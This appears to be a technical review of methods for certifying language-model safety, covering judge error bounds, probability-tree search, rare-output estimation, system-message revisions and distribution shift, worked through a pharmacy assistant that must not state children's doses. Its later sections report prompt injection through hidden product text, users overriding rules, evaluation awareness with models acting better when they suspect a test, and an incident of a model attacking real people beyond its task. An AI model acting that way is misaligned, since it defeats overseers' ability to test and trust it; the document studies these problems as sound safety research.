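Suppose a clean run limits the rate of flagged responses to 0.1%, and another certificate limits the judge's error rate to 5%. The true violation rate could then be as high as 5.1%. An assistant that states a dose in 5% of its replies can satisfy both limits if the judge misses every one of those replies and makes no other mistakes. A developer therefore can't use a judge certified only to a 5% error rate to show that the violation rate is at most 0.1%, however many tests they run. Either certificate could also be wrong, so if each has 95% confidence, the 5.1% limit has only 90%.

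Lamb and colleagues compute upper bounds on the probability that a judge's verdict, safe or unsafe, differs from the human label on a new case. Every bound they computed is above 5%. Each case is a prompt from a fixed distribution with a response from a fixed model. The judges are existing safety classifiers from the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families, with up to 8 billion parameters, which the researchers adjusted to each benchmark's labelling rules.

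Lamb and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound whose penalty is the number of bits needed to describe the adjustment. A standard adjustment took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark, and its bound was vacuous on every benchmark. They got the description down to 80 bits by training one number for each of the 32 layers of a Llama Guard model and rounding each number to 2 bits, which takes 64 bits. The other 16 bits store a scale that converts the rounded values back into weights. A separate scale for every layer would have brought the total to 576 bits.

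| Benchmark | Labelled cases | Error on new cases, five judges | Certified bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are within about two percentage points of the errors they limit, so better statistics would hardly lower them. They are high because the judges disagree with the labels too often. Even the standard adjustments, which had no useful bound, were wrong on at least 14% of new BeaverTails cases. With the best certificate in the table and a clean run of 3,000, the sum limits the true violation rate to 17%.

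The overall error rate is a crude measure for this purpose, because it counts false alarms, which can't hide a violation. Let m be the share of violations that the judge misses. It flags at least the remaining 1 − m, so

true violation rate ≤ rate of flagged responses / (1 − m)

If the rate of flagged responses is at most 0.1% and the judge misses at most 20% of violations (m ≤ 20%), the true violation rate is at most 0.125%. A judge that misses one violation in five can therefore be good enough. A judge with an overall error of 5% may not be, because when violations are rare, it could miss all of them and still have a low overall error.

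Jawad and colleagues certify the share of missed attacks in this way, using only cases that really are attacks. The sample can be small. If a judge catches 14 out of 14 violations, the Clopper–Pearson limit on m is below 20% at 95% confidence. But those 14 must be a random sample of the violations the assistant produces in use. If the assistant violates the rule once in a thousand replies, a pharmacist would have to read about 14,000 replies to find 14 violations, because a search using the judge would leave out the ones it misses. The pharmacist's labels would then certify the assistant without any judge. The pharmacy could collect violations faster by removing the rule from the system message, but those may be easier for a judge to catch than violations that occur with the rule in place.

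False alarms cause a different problem, because even an assistant that never states a dose can be flagged. If the judge flags 1% of harmless replies, 3,000 tests of that assistant produce about 30 flags. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for both missed violations and false alarms, using a small set of human labels to estimate how often the judge makes each mistake. With fewer labels, a model needs stronger evidence to pass, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring it safe at the chosen level. According to the paper, a moderately imperfect judge may be enough for testing a very safe model.

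For a limit of 0.1%, however, the correction needs a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 1% and the tester measures it on 1,000 harmless replies, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, three times the limit the pharmacy wants to prove. A pharmacist could instead read the 30 flagged replies and clear the harmless ones, which would take less work and leave only missed violations to account for.

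A judge's certificate also depends on the assistant being judged. Lamb and colleagues require the model's weights, the decoding settings, the system message and the distribution of prompts to stay the same between certification and use. Their BeaverTails certificates, for example, apply to judging responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The Egida certificates apply to a fixed mixture of ten models and not to any one of them. If the pharmacy rewrites one sentence of its system message, the distribution of its assistant's replies changes, and the certificates for both the judge and the assistant no longer hold. Renewing the judge's certificate takes one pass over a newly labelled sample. The pharmacy knows when it has edited its system message, but it may not know when the model's provider changes the weights or when customers start asking different questions.

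## Bounds on all the responses a model can give to one prompt

A test that draws one response to each prompt can miss what the model would write on another draw. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when the software always picked the likeliest token. When the researchers drew 10,000 responses to each request, 74% got at least one harmful response. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate how likely such a response is without waiting for one to turn up.

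### The tree of responses

The possible responses to one prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and the model assigns each branch a probability. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path.

Suppose the pharmacy fixes the system message and one parent's question, and examines part of the tree:

| Branch | Probability | Result |
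|---|---|---|
| "Please ask a pharmacist." | 0.70 | Complies |
| "Give 5 ml." | 0.05 | Violates |
| Everything that begins "For a child" | 0.25 | Not examined |

The probability of compliance is 0.70 if no response in the third branch complies and 0.95 if they all do, so the violation rate on this prompt is between 0.05 and 0.30. Examining more of the tree can only narrow the range. For example, if "For a child, please ask a pharmacist." has a probability of 0.20, the probability of compliance is between 0.90 and 0.95.

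These bounds hold with certainty because the probability of a branch equals the total probability of the responses in it. The calculation uses no sample, so it has no failure probability δ and doesn't assume independent cases. The bounds still depend on the judge's verdicts and apply to only one prompt.

The difficulty is the size of the tree. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and therefore about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A search can examine only a tiny part of such a tree, so the bounds are useful only if that part contains most of the probability.

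### A lower bound on harm

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. Any they miss could only increase the total, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm. They also assume that no later text can make a harmful response harmless. They can therefore stop extending a partial response as soon as it is harmful, and count all its continuations at once.

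One experiment prompted Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and a temperature of 1.0. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response, which gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because it counts only the violations that the search has found. If the pharmacy tolerates a violation rate of 0.1% on some prompt, and the search finds doses with a total probability of 0.2%, the assistant has failed. In the three-branch example, the lower bound is 0.05 and the true rate could be six times as high. When Nazeri and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4 at a temperature of 0.2, their method returned a lower bound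 of zero, which is compatible with any rate of harm.

A tiny positive bound doesn't show much either. Unless the software excludes some tokens, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 gives every token some probability, so every harmful response has a positive probability. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety", but by that standard no model sampled this way could be certified. The size of the bound matters, and so does what the judge counts as harm. In another of their experiments, the judge flagged any mention of Scapy, a widely used Python package for network traffic.

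### Searching the likeliest responses first

To show that a prompt is safe, a search must also add up the probabilities of compliant responses. The November 2026 version of *BEAVER* does this and reports both a lower and an upper bound. It keeps a list of unresolved partial responses and always extends the most probable one. Each extension takes one forward pass, a single run of the model that gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The judge classifies each complete response. The search stops when every unresolved response has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance.

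The paper proves that this order needs the fewest forward passes to reach a given tolerance, among methods that start from the empty response and extend one partial response per pass. The proof uses the fact that adding tokens can never make a response more probable. Any method has to extend every partial response whose probability is above the tolerance, and *BEAVER* extends exactly those.

The same reasoning limits how much computation the search takes. The probabilities of all partial responses of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001 and responses of at most 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes.

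However, the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved response, not their total probability. In the paper's worked example, a search with a tolerance of 0.08 stops after eight passes, with the probability of compliance bounded between 0.58 and 0.91. No unresolved response has a probability above 0.08, but their probabilities add up to 0.33. The optimal order may also not be the best for reaching a verdict. In one experiment, a search using a rival order classified 73 prompts as safe, compared with 54 for *BEAVER*, but used 30% more forward passes.

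### Three tasks and five models

The researchers tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined a request with a system message designed to make the model misbehave. The researchers called a prompt "risky" if the bounds proved a violation rate above 10%, "safe" if the bounds proved a rate of at most 10%, and "open" otherwise. "Safe" is a generous label, since a prompt could qualify even if it led a pharmacy assistant to state a dose in one reply out of twelve.

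| Task | Longest response | What counts as a violation | Average forward passes per prompt | Prompts certified risky, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | A real email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails | 19 | About the same |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | A match with a known insecure pattern | 1,139 | 1.2 times as many |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | A score of at least 0.5 from a toxicity classifier | 538 | 7.6 times as many |

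The search also used fewer forward passes than sampling on every task. On code and toxicity, it took about two minutes per prompt.

The figure of 7.6 depends on comparing *BEAVER* with an unusual sampling method, which draws complete responses and adds up the exact probability of each distinct one. The bounds from this method also hold with certainty, but drawing the same response again doesn't tighten them. On the toxicity task, *BEAVER* can also stop at the first toxic word and count every continuation as a violation, while the sampling method counts only the complete responses it has drawn. This probably explains much of the difference.

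An ordinary statistical test would have done far better than that baseline. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough to generate at least 78 responses, and 13 violations among 78 would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is above 10%. Gemma 3 12B's average violation rate on toxicity prompts was at least 68%, so the test would have shown this for most of them. The advantage of the tree search is that it removes the 5% chance of error, which matters less when the violation rate is this high.

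The researchers also built their own version of the method of Nazeri and colleagues and gave it the same budget on 50 prompts per task. This version can't certify any prompt as safe. On toxicity, it certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 47 for *BEAVER*.

### Certificates over adversarial system messages

The 300 prompts for each task were a random sample from a larger set, so the results also support a statistical claim about that set. These are the lower ends of the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the share of prompts certified as risky:

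| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

At least 42% of the privacy prompts are therefore risky for every model. Qwen3-4B does best on toxicity but not on code, so a model's certificate for one rule does not reliably predict its certificate for another.

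The set of system messages is narrower than the word "adversarial" suggests. For privacy, every message is the same description of a database assistant with a random selection from 20 extra instructions inserted between its sentences, so the privacy result covers only variations on one attack. The true share of risky prompts could be above the upper ends of the intervals, because open prompts count as not risky.

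The pharmacy would want the opposite certificate, a limit on the share of customer prompts that are unsafe. Suppose the search proved that the violation rate was at most 0.1% on each of 300 randomly chosen prompts. By the rule of 3, at most 1% of all prompts would fail that check, so the overall violation rate would be at most about 1.1%. By the same rule, 3,000 ordinary tests with no violations would give a limit of 0.1%. Exact bounds remove the noise from sampling the model's responses but not the noise from choosing the prompts.

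### Whether answers follow the reasoning before them

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer might read it to judge whether the answer will be safe. *BEAVER* tested this by fixing a piece of reasoning and bounding the answers that could follow it. The test used two reasoning models, ten prompts per task and 50 pieces of reasoning per prompt.

On toxicity, the answers mostly matched the reasoning. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, the answer was risky in 6 of 103 cases for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and in 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. On code, the reasoning predicted the answer much less reliably. When it contained a draft without insecure patterns, the final answer was still risky in 11 of 49 cases for the DeepSeek model and 80 of 164 for the Qwen3 model.

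In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft passed because it stopped just before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then supplied that line. The models therefore didn't necessarily plan one thing and do another.

The method also handles refusals poorly. The search could certify the answer as safe in only one of the 301 cases in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse. A model can word a refusal in many ways, and when each wording has a probability below the tolerance, the search leaves them all unresolved.

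### Long replies, closed models and other settings

The pharmacy's referrals would have the same problem. Suppose a typical referral is 100 tokens long, with an average uncertainty of only 0.3 nats per token. It then has a probability of about e⁻³⁰, or one in ten trillion. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop long before the end of any such referral, so it couldn't confirm that any of them complies. Violations are easier to confirm because the search can stop at the dose, but it has to reach the end of a reply to confirm that no dose appears.

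Lowering the tolerance narrows the gap between the bounds slowly. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, each tenfold cut in tolerance took about five times as many forward passes and reduced the average gap by a little over a third. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the search used about 6,100 passes per prompt and the average gap was still 15 percentage points. If this pattern continued, reducing the gap to 0.1 points would take hundreds of billions of passes per prompt.

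Capping the response length makes the search feasible but weakens the guarantee. *BEAVER* treats a response as finished when it reaches the cap, so an assistant that wrote a 40-token disclaimer and then stated a dose would count as compliant under a cap of 32. Conversations are even harder to bound, because the tree would need a branch for every message the customer might send next. The language model doesn't supply the probabilities of those messages, so the developer would have to simulate the customer.

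The search also needs the model's next-token probabilities. Companies that rent out closed models don't usually reveal these in full, so the pharmacy would have to ask its provider to run the search. Even then, the result is certain only if the provider serves the same probabilities that it verified. Two runs of the same *BEAVER* experiment disagreed on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts because the serving software returned slightly different probabilities.

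Changing the decoding settings changes the probability of every branch, so bounds for a temperature of 1 don't carry over to other temperatures. The developer can rerun the search with the settings it uses, which often takes less computation. For insecure code, the search left 144 of 300 prompts unresolved for Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 1, after an average of 1,134 forward passes. When the software always picked the most likely token, the search resolved every prompt and needed only 27 passes, because each prompt then has only one possible response.

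A bound for one prompt also doesn't apply to a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase their harmful requests and estimated the probability of a harmful response to each version. For Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for one request and 0.15% for the worst of its 25 paraphrases. Parents word the same question differently, so the pharmacy would need bounds for many versions of it.

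### Estimates and forecasts of rarer outputs

Statistical methods can reach much lower probabilities if the developer accepts an estimate instead of a bound. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random input makes a small transformer choose a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against about four billion samples.

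They compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the rare output is more common, then weights each case to correct for the change. Zollo and colleagues use the same kind of weighting when the mix of inputs changes. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that the extrapolation mainly overestimates the probability of rare events, because it treats parts of the model's activity as independent when they aren't.

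In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a large one. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, assuming that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query, the one with the highest p, by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 100,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, which means it was multiplied by 0.83. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 8.0, so the forecast p for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one in 3,000.

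Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all the set sizes tested, forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time.

The researchers applied the same method to system messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 100,000 of them, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and answered multiple-choice questions under each. The researchers forecast the highest probability that an answer such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown would reach under any system message. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no system message in the small set had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

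The forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the worst test queries indicate how the rest of the tail behaves. The "brittle" pharmacy assistant, which always states a dose on one message in a thousand and never on the others, violates the second assumption. A sample of 900 messages has a 41% chance of containing none of the bad ones. Every measured probability would then be zero, so there would be nothing to extrapolate.

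Later work, like the tree search, estimates the probability of rare responses to a single fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model altered to cause harm more often, then reweight the results. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues reach one in a billion on small models. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of their estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. If the true rate were one in 100 million, an estimate could easily be as low as one in 1.6 billion.

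Both methods need the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that needs only the model's responses, and they tested it on closed models such as GPT-5.4. They estimate how often artificial prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output, but warn that their figures don't show how often this happens in actual use.

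Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate with no sign of the error in the samples. If the altered model states doses in numbers but hardly ever in words, while the real assistant does both, the samples will probably contain no doses in words, and the estimate will then usually be too low. In a tree search, by contrast, the probability of the unexamined replies remains in the gap between the bounds.

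## Studies of system messages in use, and what they show about the assumptions

Most bounds a developer can compute hold for one system message and one distribution of inputs. In practice, companies rewrite their system messages, models follow some instructions better than others, and the messages people send differ from the ones testers use. Recent studies have measured some of this variation.

### What system messages contain

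*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system messages from 62 companies. Anthropic published 31 of them. Volunteers extracted or reconstructed the rest from products, so nobody can confirm that those are complete or accurate. Messages for chat assistants average about 5,600 words, and those for narrow assistants like the pharmacy's average about 1,400.

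Most of this text has little to do with safety. A simple classifier labeled 58% of the words as instructions about tools and protocols and 5% as safety policy. It was right on only 35 of 48 passages in a check, so these shares are rough. Lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "MUST NOT" are also mostly about other things than safety, with 639 on tool use and 56 on harmful content.

The collection contains both a published and a leaked system message for five Claude models. The published messages average about 3,100 words, a third of them on safety. The leaked messages average about 20,200 words, including thousands about tools. Only 9% of their words are on safety, but that is still more safety instruction than in the published messages (roughly 1,800 words against 1,100). If the leaks are accurate, an outside tester who certified a model with its published system message would be testing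 a different prompt from the one in the product.

Many of the messages also contain opposing instructions. The researchers found instructions to be both brief and thorough in 286 of them, and instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them in 85. Such instructions may apply to different situations, so they don't always conflict. But a real system message is rarely as clear as the pharmacy's one-sentence rule, and Jiao and colleagues' bound for prompts without examples gets weaker as a prompt becomes more ambiguous.

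### What a revision does to a certificate

Anthropic published 12 versions of the system messages for its Sonnet models between July 2024 and May 2026, about one every two months. On average, each revision added or removed 1,319 words in total. The leaked Claude messages appear to change more than ten times as much, but Patsakis and colleagues attribute this to unreliable leaks rather than changes in the product.

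Some revisions come much faster. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) lists edits that xAI made to the system message of its chatbot Grok in July 2025. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It added a similar line on 12 July, and added an instruction on 15 July not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. A four-day test of the 9 July text would have certified a message that was no longer in use.

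Any such edit voids a certificate from testing, and its effect can't be judged from its size. Rewriting a thousand words about formatting may leave the pharmacy's violation rate unchanged, while deleting its seven-word rule could raise the rate enormously.

The developer can retest after every revision, but the chances of error add up. With 12 versions, each certified at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one certificate is false could be as high as 60%. To keep it at 5%, the developer would need about 5,500 clean tests per version, instead of 3,000, to certify a limit of 0.1%. That makes about 66,000 replies in total, which is practical if software judges them but not if a pharmacist has to read them all.

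A PAC-Bayes bound allows the developer to reuse old cases, but it requires far more of them. The average Sonnet revision added about 840 words. At 1.3 tokens per word and 2.5 nats per token, those words add a penalty of about 2,700 nats, even with a prior based on the previous version. Limiting the violation rate to 0.1% would then take about 2.7 million cases without a violation.

### What instructions change inside a model

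Researchers might not need to retest models so often if they could tell from a model's internal activations how firmly an instruction controls it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much 20 short system messages change these activations in 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 100 questions with and without each message. At every layer, they compared the two sets of activations with centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 if the sets have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are completely dissimilar. They counted a layer as affected if its average score fell below 0.95.

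| Type of instruction | Example | Layers affected, average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Act as a grumpy old man who hates technology | 50% |
| Format | Respond only in bullet points | 45% |
| Subject area | Act as a cardiologist | 26% |
| Safety | Always prioritise user safety | 7% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 5% |

The three largest models showed a similar gap. In Llama 3.1 70B, persona instructions affected 82% of layers and safety instructions 9%. An instruction that removed all restrictions changed nearly the same layers as the safety instructions did, with a correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions register in models but don't deeply affect them, and that this explains why users can so often get around them.

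The measurements don't support that conclusion, because the 100 questions were ordinary ones about facts, reasoning and writing. A safety instruction shouldn't change the answers to such questions, whereas a persona is meant to change every answer. If the pharmacy's assistant obeyed its rule perfectly, it would answer a question about opening hours exactly as it would without the rule, and the measure could be close to zero.

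The measure is also insensitive to small changes. In the simplest case, where a layer's activations vary along a single direction, a bound in the paper implies that for small changes

drop in the score ≤ about 2 × (relative size of the change)²

A change of 10% would leave the score at 0.98 or higher, so the layer would count as unaffected. Yet earlier research that the paper cites found that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses, so a small change could be enough to make the model give a referral instead of a dose. The score also doesn't measure the direction of a small change. Two instructions that push the activations equally far in opposite directions can get nearly the same score, so the correlation of 0.997 doesn't show that the instructions have the same effect.

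The behavioural evidence is indirect, because Usama and Chang measured how much a model's wording varied between system messages and how much of its output looked like code, but didn't count broken rules. Models with more affected layers gave more varied responses. But the model with 4% of its layers affected still scored 0.49 for variety, compared with 0.68 for the model with 69%, so responses can change considerably even when few layers are affected.

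*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave models conflicting system and user instructions about format, wording and style. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, and its activations indicated in advance which instruction it would follow. Altering those activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four conflicts. Developers might be able to use such activations to predict failures, but they would still need to look at responses to calculate a violation rate.

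### Conflicting instructions and long conversations

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers in *Prompt Governance?* and found contradictory claims about how reliably system messages work. Some report that explicit values in a system message make unsafe outputs rarer, while others report that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between models. Of the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, some gave priority to the system message, some gave priority to the user, and others were unaffected by which of the two contained an instruction. A developer therefore can't assume that putting a rule in the system message gives it more authority.

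*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) found that models followed the system message in 84.6% of cases, on average, when the user contradicted it. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant followed its rule as often when customers told it to ignore the rule. If one customer in a thousand tried this, these attempts would add about 0.015 percentage points to the violation rate, which could still stay within a certified limit of 0.1%. If one in a hundred tried it, the attempts would add about 0.15 points and exceed the limit on their own.

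Judge models can make the same mistake as the models they assess. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) asked judge models which of two responses followed the instructions better. When the system message and the user disagreed, the judges often preferred the response that obeyed the user, and on one set of such conflicts most of them did worse than random guessing. Checking only whether a reply states a child's dose is easier, because the judge doesn't have to decide which instruction takes priority.

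Compliance also declines during long conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which users set constraints on the assistant's replies. Accuracy fell as the conversations went on, and by more than 40% when the model had to follow several constraints at once. The constraints came from users, not a system message, so the result is only indirect evidence about the pharmacy's rule. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a test with one message per conversation shows whether the model will follow the rule in its tenth reply.

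### Users, documents and earlier replies

Test inputs can also stop resembling the inputs in use because customers learn how the assistant responds and change their messages. A certificate that was correct for the earlier messages may then not hold for the later ones. For example, a parent who gets a referral may rephrase the question and try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a parent who tries 20 times has about a 2% chance of getting a dose. The problem is worse if some wordings always work. Customers may hardly ever use such a wording before the test, but if one of them shares it and it grows to 2% of messages, the violation rate rises by about two percentage points.

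Many assistants also read text from web searches, databases and documents. The pharmacy's assistant might look up a leaflet for children's paracetamol that lists the dose for every age. This would put the forbidden information into the prompt without any attack, and a test without leaflets doesn't cover that. A dishonest seller could also hide text in a product description that instructs the assistant to state doses. When text from a tool conflicted with the user, McCauley found that models followed the user in only 69.6% of cases. Defences against such text appear to be limited. Patsakis and colleagues looked for five defensive techniques in a sample with at least one system message from each of the 62 companies. They found at least one technique for 35 companies, but most of these only told the model not to reveal its system message.

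Replies within a conversation also depend on each other. A tester who collects ten replies from each of 300 conversations has 3,000 replies but only 300 independent cases. An assistant that has stated a dose once may repeat it in every later reply, so almost all its violations could fall in a few conversations. If the tester finds no violations in the 300 conversations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1% of replies, whereas 3,000 independent replies would give a bound of 0.1%.

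### How much a change in inputs can add

A developer who can limit how far the inputs in use differ from those in the tests can still give a guarantee. Let x be everything the model receives before a reply, with probability P(x) in the tests and Q(x) in use. The total variation distance between the two settings is

½ × sum over all x of |Q(x) − P(x)|

This is also the largest difference between the two settings' probabilities for any set of inputs. It is zero if the settings are identical, and 100% if no input can occur in both. Suppose again that questions about a child's dose rise from 1% of messages in the summer to 3% in the flu season, and messages of each kind otherwise stay the same. The distance is then ½ × (2% + 2%) = 2%.

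Let v(x) be the probability that the model breaks the rule on input x. Then

rate in use − rate in tests = sum over all x of (Q(x) − P(x)) × v(x)

Since v(x) is between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is largest if the model always breaks the rule on inputs that are more common in use than in the tests, and never on the others. The sum then equals the total variation distance, so

violation rate in use ≤ certified rate + total variation distance

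With a certified violation rate of 0.1% and a distance of 2%, the guarantee is that at most 2.1% of replies are violations. Over a million conversations of one message and one reply, the limit rises from 1,000 violations to 21,000. The model can come close to this limit if an extra 2% of messages use a wording that always causes a violation.

In the flu-season example, the pharmacy knows which messages have become more common, so it can reweight its old cases and get a much lower limit. The inequality is useful when the developer knows only the size of the shift. Unlike the bounds based on Wasserstein distance, it also needs no assumption about how sharply the model reacts to small changes in wording. But v(x) must be the same in both settings, so the model, the system message and the judge can't change, and x has to include everything the model can react to, such as documents, earlier replies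 and signs of a test.

More tests of the same kind reduce only the first term:

| Tests without a violation | Certified limit | Limit in use, at a distance of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

The second term depends on where the test inputs come from, not on how many there are. If a new wording never occurs in the test distribution, the developer learns no more about it from 3 million tests than from 3,000. To reduce the distance, the developer has to draw test inputs from a distribution closer to real use, or restrict which inputs can reach the model.

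The distance is also difficult to estimate. Two samples of 3,000 customer messages would have very few exact matches, so counting matches would suggest a distance near 100% even if both samples came from the same source. The developer could instead train a classifier to recognise test inputs. If it flags 60% of test inputs and 10% of inputs from real use, the distance is at least 50%. But if the classifier can't tell them apart, the distance may still be large, because the classifier may have missed a difference that affects the model's output. The classifier gives only a lower limit on the distance, so it can't provide the upper limit that the guarantee requires.

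### Models that suspect a test

A language model can act as this classifier. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. It cites an earlier study of nine leading models, where scores reached 0.83 on all transcripts and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. A score of 0.95 means that the model would rate a transcript from a test as more test-like than one from real use 95% of the time.

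Such a score sets a minimum for the total variation distance. No classifier can flag tests more often than real use by more than the distance, and it follows that

distance ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − score))

The minimum distance is 42% for a score of 0.83 and 68% for a score of 0.95. At a distance of 68%, a certified rate of 0.1% guarantees only that the rate in use is at most 68.1%. However, the transcripts in that study came from 61 sources rather than from one product's tests and traffic. If the pharmacy tested its assistant on real, unedited customer messages, the distance could be much smaller.

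We can use how often a model suspects a test to estimate the distance between test runs and real work only if we know the rate in both settings. Suppose a model considers that it might be in a test in 90% of test runs. If it did so in only 10% of its real work, the distance between the two settings would be at least 80%. If it did so in 90% of its real work too, its suspicion wouldn't distinguish them. Measuring the rate in real work would require monitoring the model's reasoning there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models are losing several of the properties that monitors rely on.

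Evaluation awareness is also increasing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

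*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the clearest recent sign that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In its experiment, Anthropic's models did a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line about being part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The post describes its results as tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment.

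This experiment also shows how loose the inequality can be. If every test included that line and no real task did, the total variation distance would be 100% for both models, so the bound would be vacuous. The actual difference was 27 percentage points for one model and 4 for the other.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of another recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. But Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, including the size and direction of the effect.

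Models can also do worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what evaluators fear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured did have one, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. How a model interprets a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it detects the test.

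A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also accompany harmful behaviour. AISI investigated an incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside its assigned task during a cybersecurity test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replays, the model often reasoned without valid grounds that its targets were simulated. A certified violation rate would be too high if a model behaves worse when it suspects a test and too low if it behaves better, so a developer can't correct for the effect without measuring it.

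Many models may show little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that found a compliance gap above 1% in only 5 of 25 models. But a gap of one percentage point is ten times the pharmacy's certified limit of 0.1%. To rule out a gap of 0.1 points, the pharmacy would need thousands of labelled replies from real conversations. It could use those same replies to certify the violation rate in use directly.

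## Building a safety claim out of these bounds

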